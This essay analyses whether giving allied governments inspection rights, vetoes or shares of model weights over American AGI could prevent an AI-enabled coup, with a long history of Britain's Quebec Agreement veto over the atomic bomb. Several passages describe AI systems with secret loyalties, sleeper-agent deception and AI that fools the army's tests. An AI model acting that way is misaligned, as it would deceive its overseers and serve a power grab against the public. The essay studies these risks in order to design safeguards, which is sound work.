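# Allied participation as a safeguard against power concentration within the United States

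## How AI could let a few people seize power, and where allies might come in

Allied participation means giving friendly foreign governments a formal role in overseeing American AGI or deciding what happens to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. People propose allied participation for several reasons, including to share costs, to spread the benefits more widely, and to guard against a seizure of power within the United States. If Britain or Japan had the right to inspect American AGI, or to veto some uses of it, a president, an official or the head of an AI company might find it harder to use AGI to take over the country.

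The United States has domestic checks on would-be autocrats, such as Congress, the courts, the states, the armed forces and the voters, and none of them depends on allies. Some researchers look to allies for an additional safeguard because they worry that AI could weaken most of these checks at once. Would-be rulers have always needed the cooperation of many other people, and AI might remove that need.

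### Why rulers have needed other people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes two main kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to take power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting head of government removes the checks on his power, typically by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law until nobody can stop him. An executive coup can take years, and it is hard to say exactly when it happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was an authoritarian state by 2020.

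A military coup can succeed without the support of most soldiers. Davidson, following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers badly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They take the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and rely on everyone else's silence to make the claim believable. A tenth of the army might manage this even if most of the rest preferred the old government, so long as the rest did not know that about one another. Governing afterwards can require broader support. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

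An executive coup needs cooperation at every stage. Officials must carry out the orders and prosecutors must bring the cases, and any of them can refuse, delay or leak. The leader has to keep giving them justifications they can accept. In the United States, the leader would also face soldiers who are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other. Davidson thinks mature democracies are pretty robust against military coups for reasons like these, but that their recent record against executive coups looks worse.

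AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs. In an AI-enabled coup, advanced AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus on AI that beats top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyberattack and similar skills, and they wrote in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. They estimate that by 2030 an AI project could run one to ten billion copies of an AI worker, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain for the same work. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The assumption about computation is a big one, but even a hundredth of that workforce would be many times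 larger than the US federal government's.

### Three ways in which AI raises the risk

The most direct danger in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. An AI system is loyal in this sense if its training leads it to follow that leader's instructions when they conflict with other instructions. Suppose the armed forces, under pressure from a foreign rival, buy robots that can replace soldiers. The president insists that as commander-in-chief he must be able to command them. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first. Some of the robots will then follow an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the armed forces bought them.

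The three authors expect armies to look closely for such a glaring flaw, but they think a war, or the threat of one, could rush the purchase. They also point out that the right behaviour is hard to specify. Presidents have legitimate authority, and it is not obvious what a robot should do when the president and a court disagree about the law. This second difficulty seems more serious, because it would remain even if everyone acted in good faith.

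A secret loyalty is harder to guard against. It is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. In one published scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him and orders them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to himself. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. Years later the army buys equipment that these systems designed, and the army's own tests find nothing, because the systems have put a lot of effort into passing them.

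Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. In 2025 the authors still considered such deception crude and easy to discover, and they thought it would be very difficult to plant in a prominent system without colleagues noticing. Automation would remove those colleagues, and auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to its training data. The authors concede that detection methods will improve too. It is unclear whether concealment or detection will have the advantage, and much of the case for outside inspection depends on the answer.

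Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The number of leading projects might shrink because costs rise, because one project uses its own AI to speed up its research and outpaces the rest, or because a government merges them. Access could also narrow within a project. Managers would have good security reasons to restrict access to a system that is superb at hacking, but a chief executive or a president might be able to demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, few human researchers need to use the best models. Someone with exclusive access could get better political and legal advice than all of their opponents, or break into military systems. They could do this even if AI were not widely used in the army or the civil service, whereas the two kinds of loyalty matter most when it is.

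The three factors reinforce each other. For example, obedient AI researchers can plant secret loyalties, and a president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser can ask it how to overcome congressional opposition to loyal robots.

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so this argument is about what sufficiently capable systems would make possible. Its historical claims are well supported. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and mature democracies have rarely seen even an attempt. Its predictions rest on plausible guesses about how far one project could get ahead of the others and how much of an army would be automated.

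### A president and a company head

One scenario in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report is an executive coup. A head of state cites national security to move all leading AI development into a new agency, and keeps the best systems for his personal use. The systems write his campaign messages, and his party wins by landslides. They also help him watch the population and pick which opponents to take to court. He then has them carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can oppose him.

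In the other scenario, a company automates its own research, then most office work, then physical work. It raises trillions of dollars and fills the country with factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. The drones disable key military and government officials, and he announces that he is acting head of state.

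The president begins with lawful authority, and many of his steps look like ordinary politics. The company head has no such authority and has to hide his intentions until late. The two cases also differ in who can intervene. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government starts with far more force than any company, can monitor the company, and can take control of it if it becomes too powerful. Nobody in the country has that kind of power over a project the government itself runs. Other governments might be able to intervene if they could make credible threats or already had some control over the project.

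Bringing AGI under government control guards against a power grab by the company head, but it is also the first step in the president's coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a government-led project, at least if the first AGI might come to dominate the world, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. But its *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. Allied participation is attractive partly because it seems to allow a project strong enough to keep companies in check while several governments watch the one that hosts it.

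### Where matters stood in late 2026

The strongest AI models at the end of 2026 are American, and private companies own them. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

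The federal government does not appear to have its own project to build AGI. The closest thing to one among the orders on the White House's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, a programme for applying AI to scientific research.

The executive has shown, however, that it can intervene in how the companies operate. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted its restrictions at the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use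 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump was also exploring government stakes in AI companies, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026).

Companies do sometimes resist. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. If he is right, a company's refusal is a real check on a president, but it exposes the company to retaliation.

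The administration's tone towards the industry was friendlier in the autumn. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six leading developers are part of the accord. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry it out under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself on safety and security (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

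The Commerce Department already reviews new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the process is voluntary. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that relies heavily on companies to police themselves. The task force has 120 days for its work, and in early October its co-chair, Scott Kupor, thought it was too soon to say what the group would recommend.

Neither scenario can be ruled out on this evidence. Federal oversight of company heads is mostly voluntary. The president has not centralised AI development, but within two months his administration got models withdrawn and decided who could use new ones.

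### Which allies, and what they would do

Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sketches a US-led project to build AGI, in which the United States holds the largest share and other governments take part. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those last four are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips, so they have something Washington needs. For instance, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

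MacAskill leaves Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of those chips, off the list of founders to improve the chance that China will join in some capacity. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international say over AGI.

Another list could be drawn from the international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names Singapore, France and Italy as members, none of which is on MacAskill's list, and does not name the Netherlands or New Zealand, which are on it. A country can be good at testing models without having any leverage over the chip supply, and vice versa.

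The possible roles for allies differ mainly in what an ally could do when it disagreed with Washington. A right to information would let it learn what American AGI can do and who is using it, and raise the alarm if necessary. A right to inspect or test would let it gather its own evidence instead of relying on Washington's word. A right to consultation would let it be informed and heard before a decision, but not stop it. With a consent right, or veto, the decision could not lawfully go ahead unless the ally agreed. A vote lies somewhere between consultation and consent, depending on how many votes the others have. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar touch on both ends of this range, from sharing information with allied countries to agreements like the one Britain and the United States made at Quebec on the atomic bomb.

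All of these are legal rights, and a president attempting a coup may ignore them. MacAskill would therefore also give allies some physical control over the project. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and each founding member would keep a part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so splitting the weights is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself.

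Allies would start from a weak position. Segal doubts that middle powers can build AI industries that would free them from dependence on the United States and China, and he expects them to fall further behind if AI begins to improve itself quickly. The US government has also shown little sign of wanting allies' help with oversight. Trump said the Super Intelligence Force will approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but his list does not include allied governments (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

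## The argument for allied participation, premise by premise

The case for giving allies a role rests on several separate claims, and the safeguard could fail if just one of them is false. No single author sets out the whole chain, but anyone who favours allied participation as a guard against a power grab needs something like this:

1. An American president, official or company head could use AGI to seize power.
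2. Allied governments would learn of the attempt in time to act.
3. They would object to it.
4. They would have a right to refuse, or some practical means of doing so.
5. Their refusal would hold against someone willing to break the agreement.
6. The protection would be worth its cost in delay.
7. It would add to the protection that Americans already get from domestic checks.

Claims 2 to 5 all have to hold in the same crisis. Suppose allies have an 80% chance of learning of the attempt in time, and each later step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. The safeguard then works about 41% of the time, much less than an ally's 80% chance of objecting. That would still greatly reduce the risk of dictatorship, so the argument doesn't need certainty at any step.

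Each step could fail. Allied inspectors might visit every data centre and still miss an AI system's secret loyalty. Allied leaders might know what was happening and keep quiet because the president had promised them cheap access to AI. They might protest but have only a right to be consulted. Or they might have a treaty veto that they can't enforce because the computers are in Virginia, guarded by American soldiers.

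The main reason to expect allies to add to domestic checks is that the president cannot dismiss their officials. He appoints the attorney general and commands the army, but he has no such power over the British prime minister.

### Who makes the argument

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want allies involved, but only as one safeguard among many. They are wary of a single national AGI project because nobody outside it would know enough to find a secret loyalty in its systems, and the government and the army would depend on one supplier. If the United States builds such a project anyway, they want it overseen by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and "ideally by allied nations".

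Their advice on sharing information treats allies similarly. When a project can't publish something for security reasons, they think it essential that a significant number of its employees still see it, along with executive officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Allied countries, academics and journalists should see it where possible. They would go further with AI that is very good at political strategy, sharing it with foreign governments even if it is too dangerous to release to everyone.

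MacAskill gives allies a much bigger role. In his Forethought note on an international project, he says most of the gains come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. In their Forethought essay on world government, he and Hadshar want several governments to have real control over the first AGI project because it might come to dominate the world. If one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose this.

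Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run effects of AI, made a similar case to 80,000 Hours in 2024. He wants political authority over AI, and the means of enforcing it, to reflect several factions and several countries. Otherwise, one faction in one country might force the rest of the world into a bad outcome, perhaps permanently. He also thinks that if several states develop an AI system under a treaty, they should build it to follow the treaty's terms and not to help any one member undermine the project.

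Shulman's idea could help a refusal hold, because a president who tore up the treaty would still need the AI's help, and the AI would not give it. But this works only if the AI would also resist an illegal attempt to reprogram it and the other members can tell that it has no hidden loyalties. Shulman warns that a country behind in AI has limited ability to check the leading country's systems for itself.

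In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) instead proposes that a group of democracies fund independent non-profit laboratories, which would share their progress on AI for defending against rogue AI. He worries that if a single country controls the most advanced AI and its democracy collapses, all of humanity could be in danger. Under his proposal, if democracy collapsed in one of the countries, the others would have comparable AI of their own.

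Bengio's plan would require allies to be near the frontier of AI themselves, but they would not need a veto over decisions in Washington. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a partnership of mid-sized powers could reach the frontier, even though the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5%. Davidson thinks catching up would be very hard for them and doesn't recommend trying. If he is right, allies need some kind of control over American AI, and every claim in the chain matters.

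### Would allied leaders object?

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member will fear that the others could disempower it, so the members will probably demand checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

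A worked example shows how strong the point about the median could be. Assume that any leader has a 10% chance of being a would-be autocrat, someone who would take dictatorial power if he could. A project run by one leader therefore has a 10% chance of being run by a would-be autocrat. Now suppose that nine countries run the project, the number of founders MacAskill proposes, and that five of the nine leaders must agree to any decision. Suppose also that the leaders are independent, meaning that each one's chance of being a would-be autocrat is 10% whatever the others are like.

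The chance that five particular leaders are would-be autocrats and the other four are not is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%. There are 126 ways to choose five leaders out of nine, so the chance that exactly five are would-be autocrats is about 0.083%. Adding the cases with six or more gives about 0.09%, so the coalition cuts the 10% risk from a single leader by a factor of more than a hundred.

MacAskill and Hadshar make a similar calculation in a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the version of their essay on the forum LessWrong. If each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and four countries would have to cooperate to do it, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. They call this a very simplified model. The nine-leader result is also sensitive to the starting guess. If each leader's chance is 20% instead of 10%, the chance of an autocratic majority is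 about 2%, more than twenty times higher.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. A recession, a war or a wave of anger at incumbents can bring similar politicians to power in several countries at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of such a wave, and that 40% of leaders are would-be autocrats during it, against one in fifteen in ordinary times. Each leader still has a 10% chance overall of being a would-be autocrat, but the chance of an autocratic majority rises to about 2.7%, thirty times what it would be if leaders were independent. Nearly all of that risk arises during the wave, when Americans would also be most likely to need help.

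There is some evidence that an authoritarian wave could find support. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join a project thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. They use it to suggest that these countries are relatively safe, since the figure across the whole survey was 64%. But nearly a third of the public is still a large base for an authoritarian politician.

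The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the American president could make the project autocratic without other countries' cooperation. The exponent in MacAskill and Hadshar's formula is the number of countries that would have to cooperate to do this. If the United States could do it alone, the exponent is one and the chance is again 20%, the same as with no coalition. A president might do it lawfully, since MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes and let a simple majority settle most questions, or he might seize the data centres.

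The arithmetic mostly shows that allied leaders are unlikely to want a dictatorship themselves. Even if the American president is a would-be autocrat, the chance that at least four of the other eight leaders are too is only about 0.5%, assuming that each has a 10% chance of being one and that these chances are independent. The calculation doesn't cover whether the other leaders would do anything about him.

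### What allies would want

Allied leaders may have no authoritarian ambitions and still care more about their own countries' safety than about Americans' rights. The fear among members that MacAskill describes gives them a strong motive to stop Washington from using AGI against their countries, but a much weaker one to stop a president from using it against Congress.

Davidson's essay for Forethought, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, shows how much these aims can differ. He advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use their leverage to keep their access to American AI. As a back-up, he says they should insist that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, be designed to refuse to crush them. A president could grant all of these demands and still rule as a dictator at home. Similarly, *A Blueprint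 for Multinational Advanced AI Development* bases its case for a partnership on the partners' own sovereignty, democratic values, economic growth and security.

Davidson thinks allies have reasons to want a democratic United States. They would expect a democracy to be more likely to maintain a strong alliance with other democracies. They would also want several American companies competing to sell them cheap AI, which would be difficult if one man controlled all of it. And if the United States came to dominate the world, a later failure of its political system would affect every country.

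The danger of a global failure seems like the best reason for allies to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone who took over the leading AI country might go on to take control of the rest of the world. A president who had escaped every check at home would have little reason to keep his promises to Japan. But allied leaders would have to believe that AGI would be that powerful, and believe it early enough to act. A government that saw AI as mainly an economic matter might well take the cheap access and say nothing.

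Americans could sometimes benefit even if allies acted only in their own interest. For example, MacAskill's draft treaty would require a supermajority to set limits on what the AI is trained to value, and he thinks these limits should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. Allies would want the rule against loyalty to a country for their own protection. They would lose nothing by accepting the rule against loyalty to a person, which would deny a president or company head the obedient robot army they would need to seize power.

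Their interests overlap much less when a president uses AI in domestic politics. The early steps of an executive coup do not threaten Canada or the Netherlands directly, and a foreign government that objected would appear to be meddling in an American election. I think this is the weakest part of the claim that allies would object, because the early steps are the easiest to reverse.

### Deterrence

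Allied oversight might also discourage attempts to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that leaders may contemplate such attempts only if they have a clear opportunity, so safeguards could help by preventing those opportunities.

This makes an unreliable safeguard more valuable than it looks. Suppose a leader thinks that failure, which might mean prison, would be four times as bad for him as success would be good. If he weighs the odds, he will try only when his chance of success is above 80%. Allied inspectors and vetoes that cut his chance from 85% to 75% would therefore deter him, even though an attempt would probably still have succeeded.

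Deterrence should work best against a risky power grab that begins at a definite moment, such as a company head ordering drones to attack the government. It seems less promising against a president who takes many small steps, most of which he could deny or reverse, and who may not decide to become a dictator until late in the process. A president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office also has less to lose. And if allies were about to receive a veto, he would have a reason to act before they got it.

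The same authors hope that leaders will agree to limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt a coup. A president might dislike allied inspection for himself but welcome it for a successor from the other party. This is a reason to settle allies' rights well before AGI arrives, because whoever turns out to be in charge will find the bargain less attractive.

### The alternatives

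Whether allied participation disperses power depends on the alternative. It does compared with a project run by the US government alone, because it gives other governments some say. MacAskill adds that an international project would be more legitimate, more likely to share its benefits, and possibly further ahead of its rivals, which would give it more time to pause when the technology became dangerous.

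He also lists drawbacks. More bureaucracy could make the project fall behind competitors, or mishandle a dangerous system and lose control of it. More participants could make its secrets harder to protect. To limit bureaucracy, Forethought's overview of the series containing his proposal suggests giving other countries influence over only a few decisions and letting the United States run things day to day. That would save time but give up some of the protection, because allies might have a say in when the project deploys a model but none in how a president then uses it.

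The comparison with several regulated companies is much less favourable. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines the effects of merging Western AI development. A merger would remove the competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and reduce the pressure to sell the best AI to everyone else. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, because the president can give more attention to one project than to five.

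Their best guess was that a merger would be bad on balance because it concentrates power, though they stressed how uncertain this was. A single project could have checks and balances, but a later leader could reverse these policies more easily than he could abolish competition. They asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. Allied participation is one possible answer, since outsiders would hold some of the checks, but it is a good answer only if those outsiders can enforce a refusal.

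MacAskill accepts much of this. When he compares an international project with regulated private companies, he lists reduced innovation and the concentration and abuse of power among the international project's costs. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but concentration of power is among his main hesitations. In *How to make the future better* he calls for governance that is "ideally multilateral or at least widely distributed", which leaves room for other ways of spreading control.

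Well-regulated companies may not be a realistic alternative, however. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a race among a handful of companies that nobody meaningfully regulates and that are limited only by money and physical constraints. This is a little too strong, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month. But it suggests that the fair comparison is with companies under light and erratic supervision, and that the head of such a company is more dangerous than the one in MacAskill's table.

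Allies could also take part without a merger if several American companies kept competing and British or Japanese inspectors had access to all of them. This would avoid the concentration that Hadshar and Davidson fear, which comes from combining the projects, and each company would still have rivals able to spot a secret loyalty in its systems. The arrangement would do less to constrain a president, because the companies all answer to the same federal government, and inspectors with no say over its orders could do little more than report those orders.

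## Consultation and consent, and Britain's say over the American atomic bomb

An ally that wants more than information could seek the right to be consulted, the right to withhold consent, or physical control over something the project needs. These differ in what happens when the ally objects.

Suppose Washington wants to put a new AI model to military use and Britain objects. With a right to information, Britain might learn of the decision only afterwards. With a right to consultation, Washington would have to hear Britain's objections first but could still go ahead. A right to consent, or veto, would reverse that default, so the model would stay out of military use if the two governments could not agree.

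An ally has physical control when it holds something the US government needs in order to act, such as part of an encryption key. A president willing to break a promise to respect the ally's veto would still have to obtain that part of the key.

In the autumn of 1947, under a secret wartime agreement, the United States could not use the atomic bomb against another country without Britain's consent. Britain also had something close to physical control over the output of American atomic plants, because it held a stockpile of uranium ore and was receiving half of the new supply. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that without the British stocks and Britain's share of the ore from the Belgian Congo, the plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity.

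Even if the prime minister had refused consent to an atomic strike, the Americans would still have had the bombs and the crews to drop them. Refusing to release the ore would have caused a shortage that the president could not have made up by giving an order, but it would not have stopped him from using the bombs already built. Likewise, an ally that withholds chips might slow down the next AI model without stopping a president from using the one he has.

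An ally can also have one of these powers without the others. In 1947 Britain had a legal right to veto an American atomic strike, but American law already kept it from learning much about the weapons.

### The bargain at Quebec

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 is probably the closest precedent for an allied veto over AGI. The United States was building a weapon of unprecedented power, and it gave Britain, a fellow democracy, a formal veto over its use.

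Britain won this veto when its bargaining position was already weakening. In 1941 its scientists were ahead of the Americans, and it was slow to take up Roosevelt's offer of a joint project. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Churchill that Britain's lead was "a dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. The Americans overtook the British that year and then stopped sharing information. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume sharing, and the two leaders signed the agreement on 19 August 1943.

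In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain and the United States promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent", and not to share information about it with anyone else unless both agreed. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to the industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy after the war, beyond what the president considered fair. The stated reason was that the United States was bearing most of the cost of production.

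The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree on the programme of work in the United States and Britain, review it, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about the agreement's meaning. Its members and their technical advisers were to exchange information on every part of the project. Information on the design and operation of large plants, however, could be exchanged only under special arrangements that the committee approved.

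The committee could not approve or forbid an attack, since consent was a matter for the two governments. The text does not specify how a government should give its consent, how long the promise would last, or what would happen if either government broke it. Roosevelt could also have vetoed a British atomic attack, but only the United States was building the plants to make a bomb.

### How Britain gave its consent

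Britain used its right of consent once, to approve the use of the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) reconstructs the process from British archives. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Anderson asked Churchill for his views on 2 May, and Churchill took nearly three weeks to send a short reply. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day. Churchill took another four weeks to return them with minor changes, and he initialled the final version on 1 July.

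Wilson gave the answer at the Pentagon on 4 July. Bundy and Makins (1945) recorded it in a few lines of *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, later published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Wilson said that his government concurred in using the weapon against Japan, and added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming meeting near Berlin. The committee "took note". As Hymans points out, this was blanket consent. It covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose. Britain gave it twelve days before the first atomic test.

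In Hymans's account, nobody proposed refusing consent. Churchill later wrote that there was never a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. Hymans quotes Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British atomic programme, who thought that British ministers had not felt they needed to form a view on the question.

Several officials had doubts about how the Americans would use the bomb. Gowing found that Anderson was deeply concerned. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went on his own initiative to Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told him in March 1945 that Britain could not intervene in the American debate at that stage. Cherwell trusted the Americans to propose a way to avoid an arms race before they used the bomb, but they made no such proposal.

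These men had tried to intervene a year earlier. In March 1944 Anderson warned Churchill that without international control of atomic energy there would be an arms race with the Soviet Union, and asked him to brief the War Cabinet and the chiefs of staff. Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Anderson and his colleagues then helped the Danish physicist Niels Bohr put the case in person to Churchill, who scolded him and refused to listen. They next helped Bohr reach Roosevelt, hoping that the president would persuade Churchill.

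In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected international control of atomic weapons in a private memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. They wrote that the bomb might perhaps be used against the Japanese "after mature consideration", and that the Japanese should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered.

Churchill kept the subject so secret that few people in Britain could have argued for a refusal. The chiefs of staff did not know enough to have an opinion. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister days before the bombing of Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. In practice, Churchill alone held the British veto. An allied veto over AGI could end up the same way if only the prime minister and a few advisers had clearance to know what they were approving.

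Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so readily. The official historians Gowing and John Ehrman thought the British knew they were too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that they hoped to be rewarded with cooperation after the war. Others, such as Martin Sherwin, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks he wanted to bind Britain and America together permanently and had not grasped how much the bomb would change. The slow replies fit Hymans's view, and Churchill began to talk about the bomb's vast potential only on 22 July, after reading the full report of the test. But Hymans admits there is little solid evidence about Churchill's motives before then.

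On any of these accounts, Britain wanted something from Washington that it would have put at risk by refusing consent. The same is probably true of any ally close enough to the United States to be given a veto.

Because Britain had a veto, the Americans asked for its consent. They did so more than two months before the bombing and formally recorded the answer. It is unclear whether they would have accepted a refusal. Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain simply vetoing the bombing if the Americans were determined to go ahead. He takes more seriously the possibility that Britain could have influenced them in 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled. If he is right, early consultation might have achieved more than a late veto could, though Churchill never let his officials try it properly.

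### How the veto ended

The veto lasted less than four and a half years. Britain lost most of what it had gained from the bargain well before that.

In the Hyde Park memorandum, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan unless both governments decided to end it. The promise was so secret that after Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In November 1945 officials from the two countries drafted terms that would have required each government to consult the other before using the bomb, but not to get its consent. Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister also signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation".

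The talks on a new agreement broke down in April 1946. In a later State Department memorandum, *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson explains that the American members of the committee worried that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register a new agreement, and that the publicity would upset the negotiations at the United Nations on international control. Truman also told Attlee that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to include helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

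Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act tightly restricted information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials. It also banned exchanges with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The legislators did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain. The act left Britain's veto in place but ended most of the technical cooperation Britain had expected in return for its wartime work.

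The British soon showed that they were willing to trade the veto away. Early in 1947, when Congress still had not heard of the agreement, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked the British diplomat Roger Makins how he would view cancelling the requirement for mutual consent. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Makins saw no objection if the cancellation was part of a larger settlement.

On 5 May 1947 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for both houses of Congress, learned that half of the Congo's uranium ore was going to Britain. Senator Tom Connally was astonished that the British knew how to make a bomb at all. A week later Dean Acheson told the committee that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg were outraged that a foreign government had a say over the most powerful weapon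 in the American arsenal. In August Hickenlooper wrote to the secretary of state, George Marshall, that the agreement was "intolerable".

Vandenberg had leverage because he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the administration needed him to get its aid for Europe through Congress. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by Forrestal, then secretary of defense, records a meeting with the two senators in November 1947. Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson, told them that the State Department wanted to scrap the veto and have Britain ship most of its 3,250 tons of uranium to Canada. Vandenberg was satisfied with this plan but warned that if it failed, he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain. Later that month he said he would accept no arrangement that required the United States even to consult another country before using the bomb.

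The State Department had already rejected trading aid for ore. George Kennan, its head of policy planning, argued that aid had to be justified on its own merits, and that news of such a trade might wreck both the aid programme and the uranium deal. But the threat still affected the talks. Lovett told Marshall that they were urgent because the department wanted to keep the atomic issues out of the congressional debate on European recovery (Lovett, 1947, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*). When the talks opened on 10 December, Lovett warned the British that Congress might intervene if the countries did not settle their differences.

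The veto caused little difficulty in the negotiations. Lovett said it should be ended, and the British already knew what the Americans wanted. The ore was much harder to agree on. The Americans asked for all the ore produced in 1948 and 1949, plus a considerable part of the British stockpile. The British negotiators had authority to discuss little beyond 1948 and wanted the ore in Britain to stay there. After two days of increasingly complicated arguments, they flew home to consult their government.

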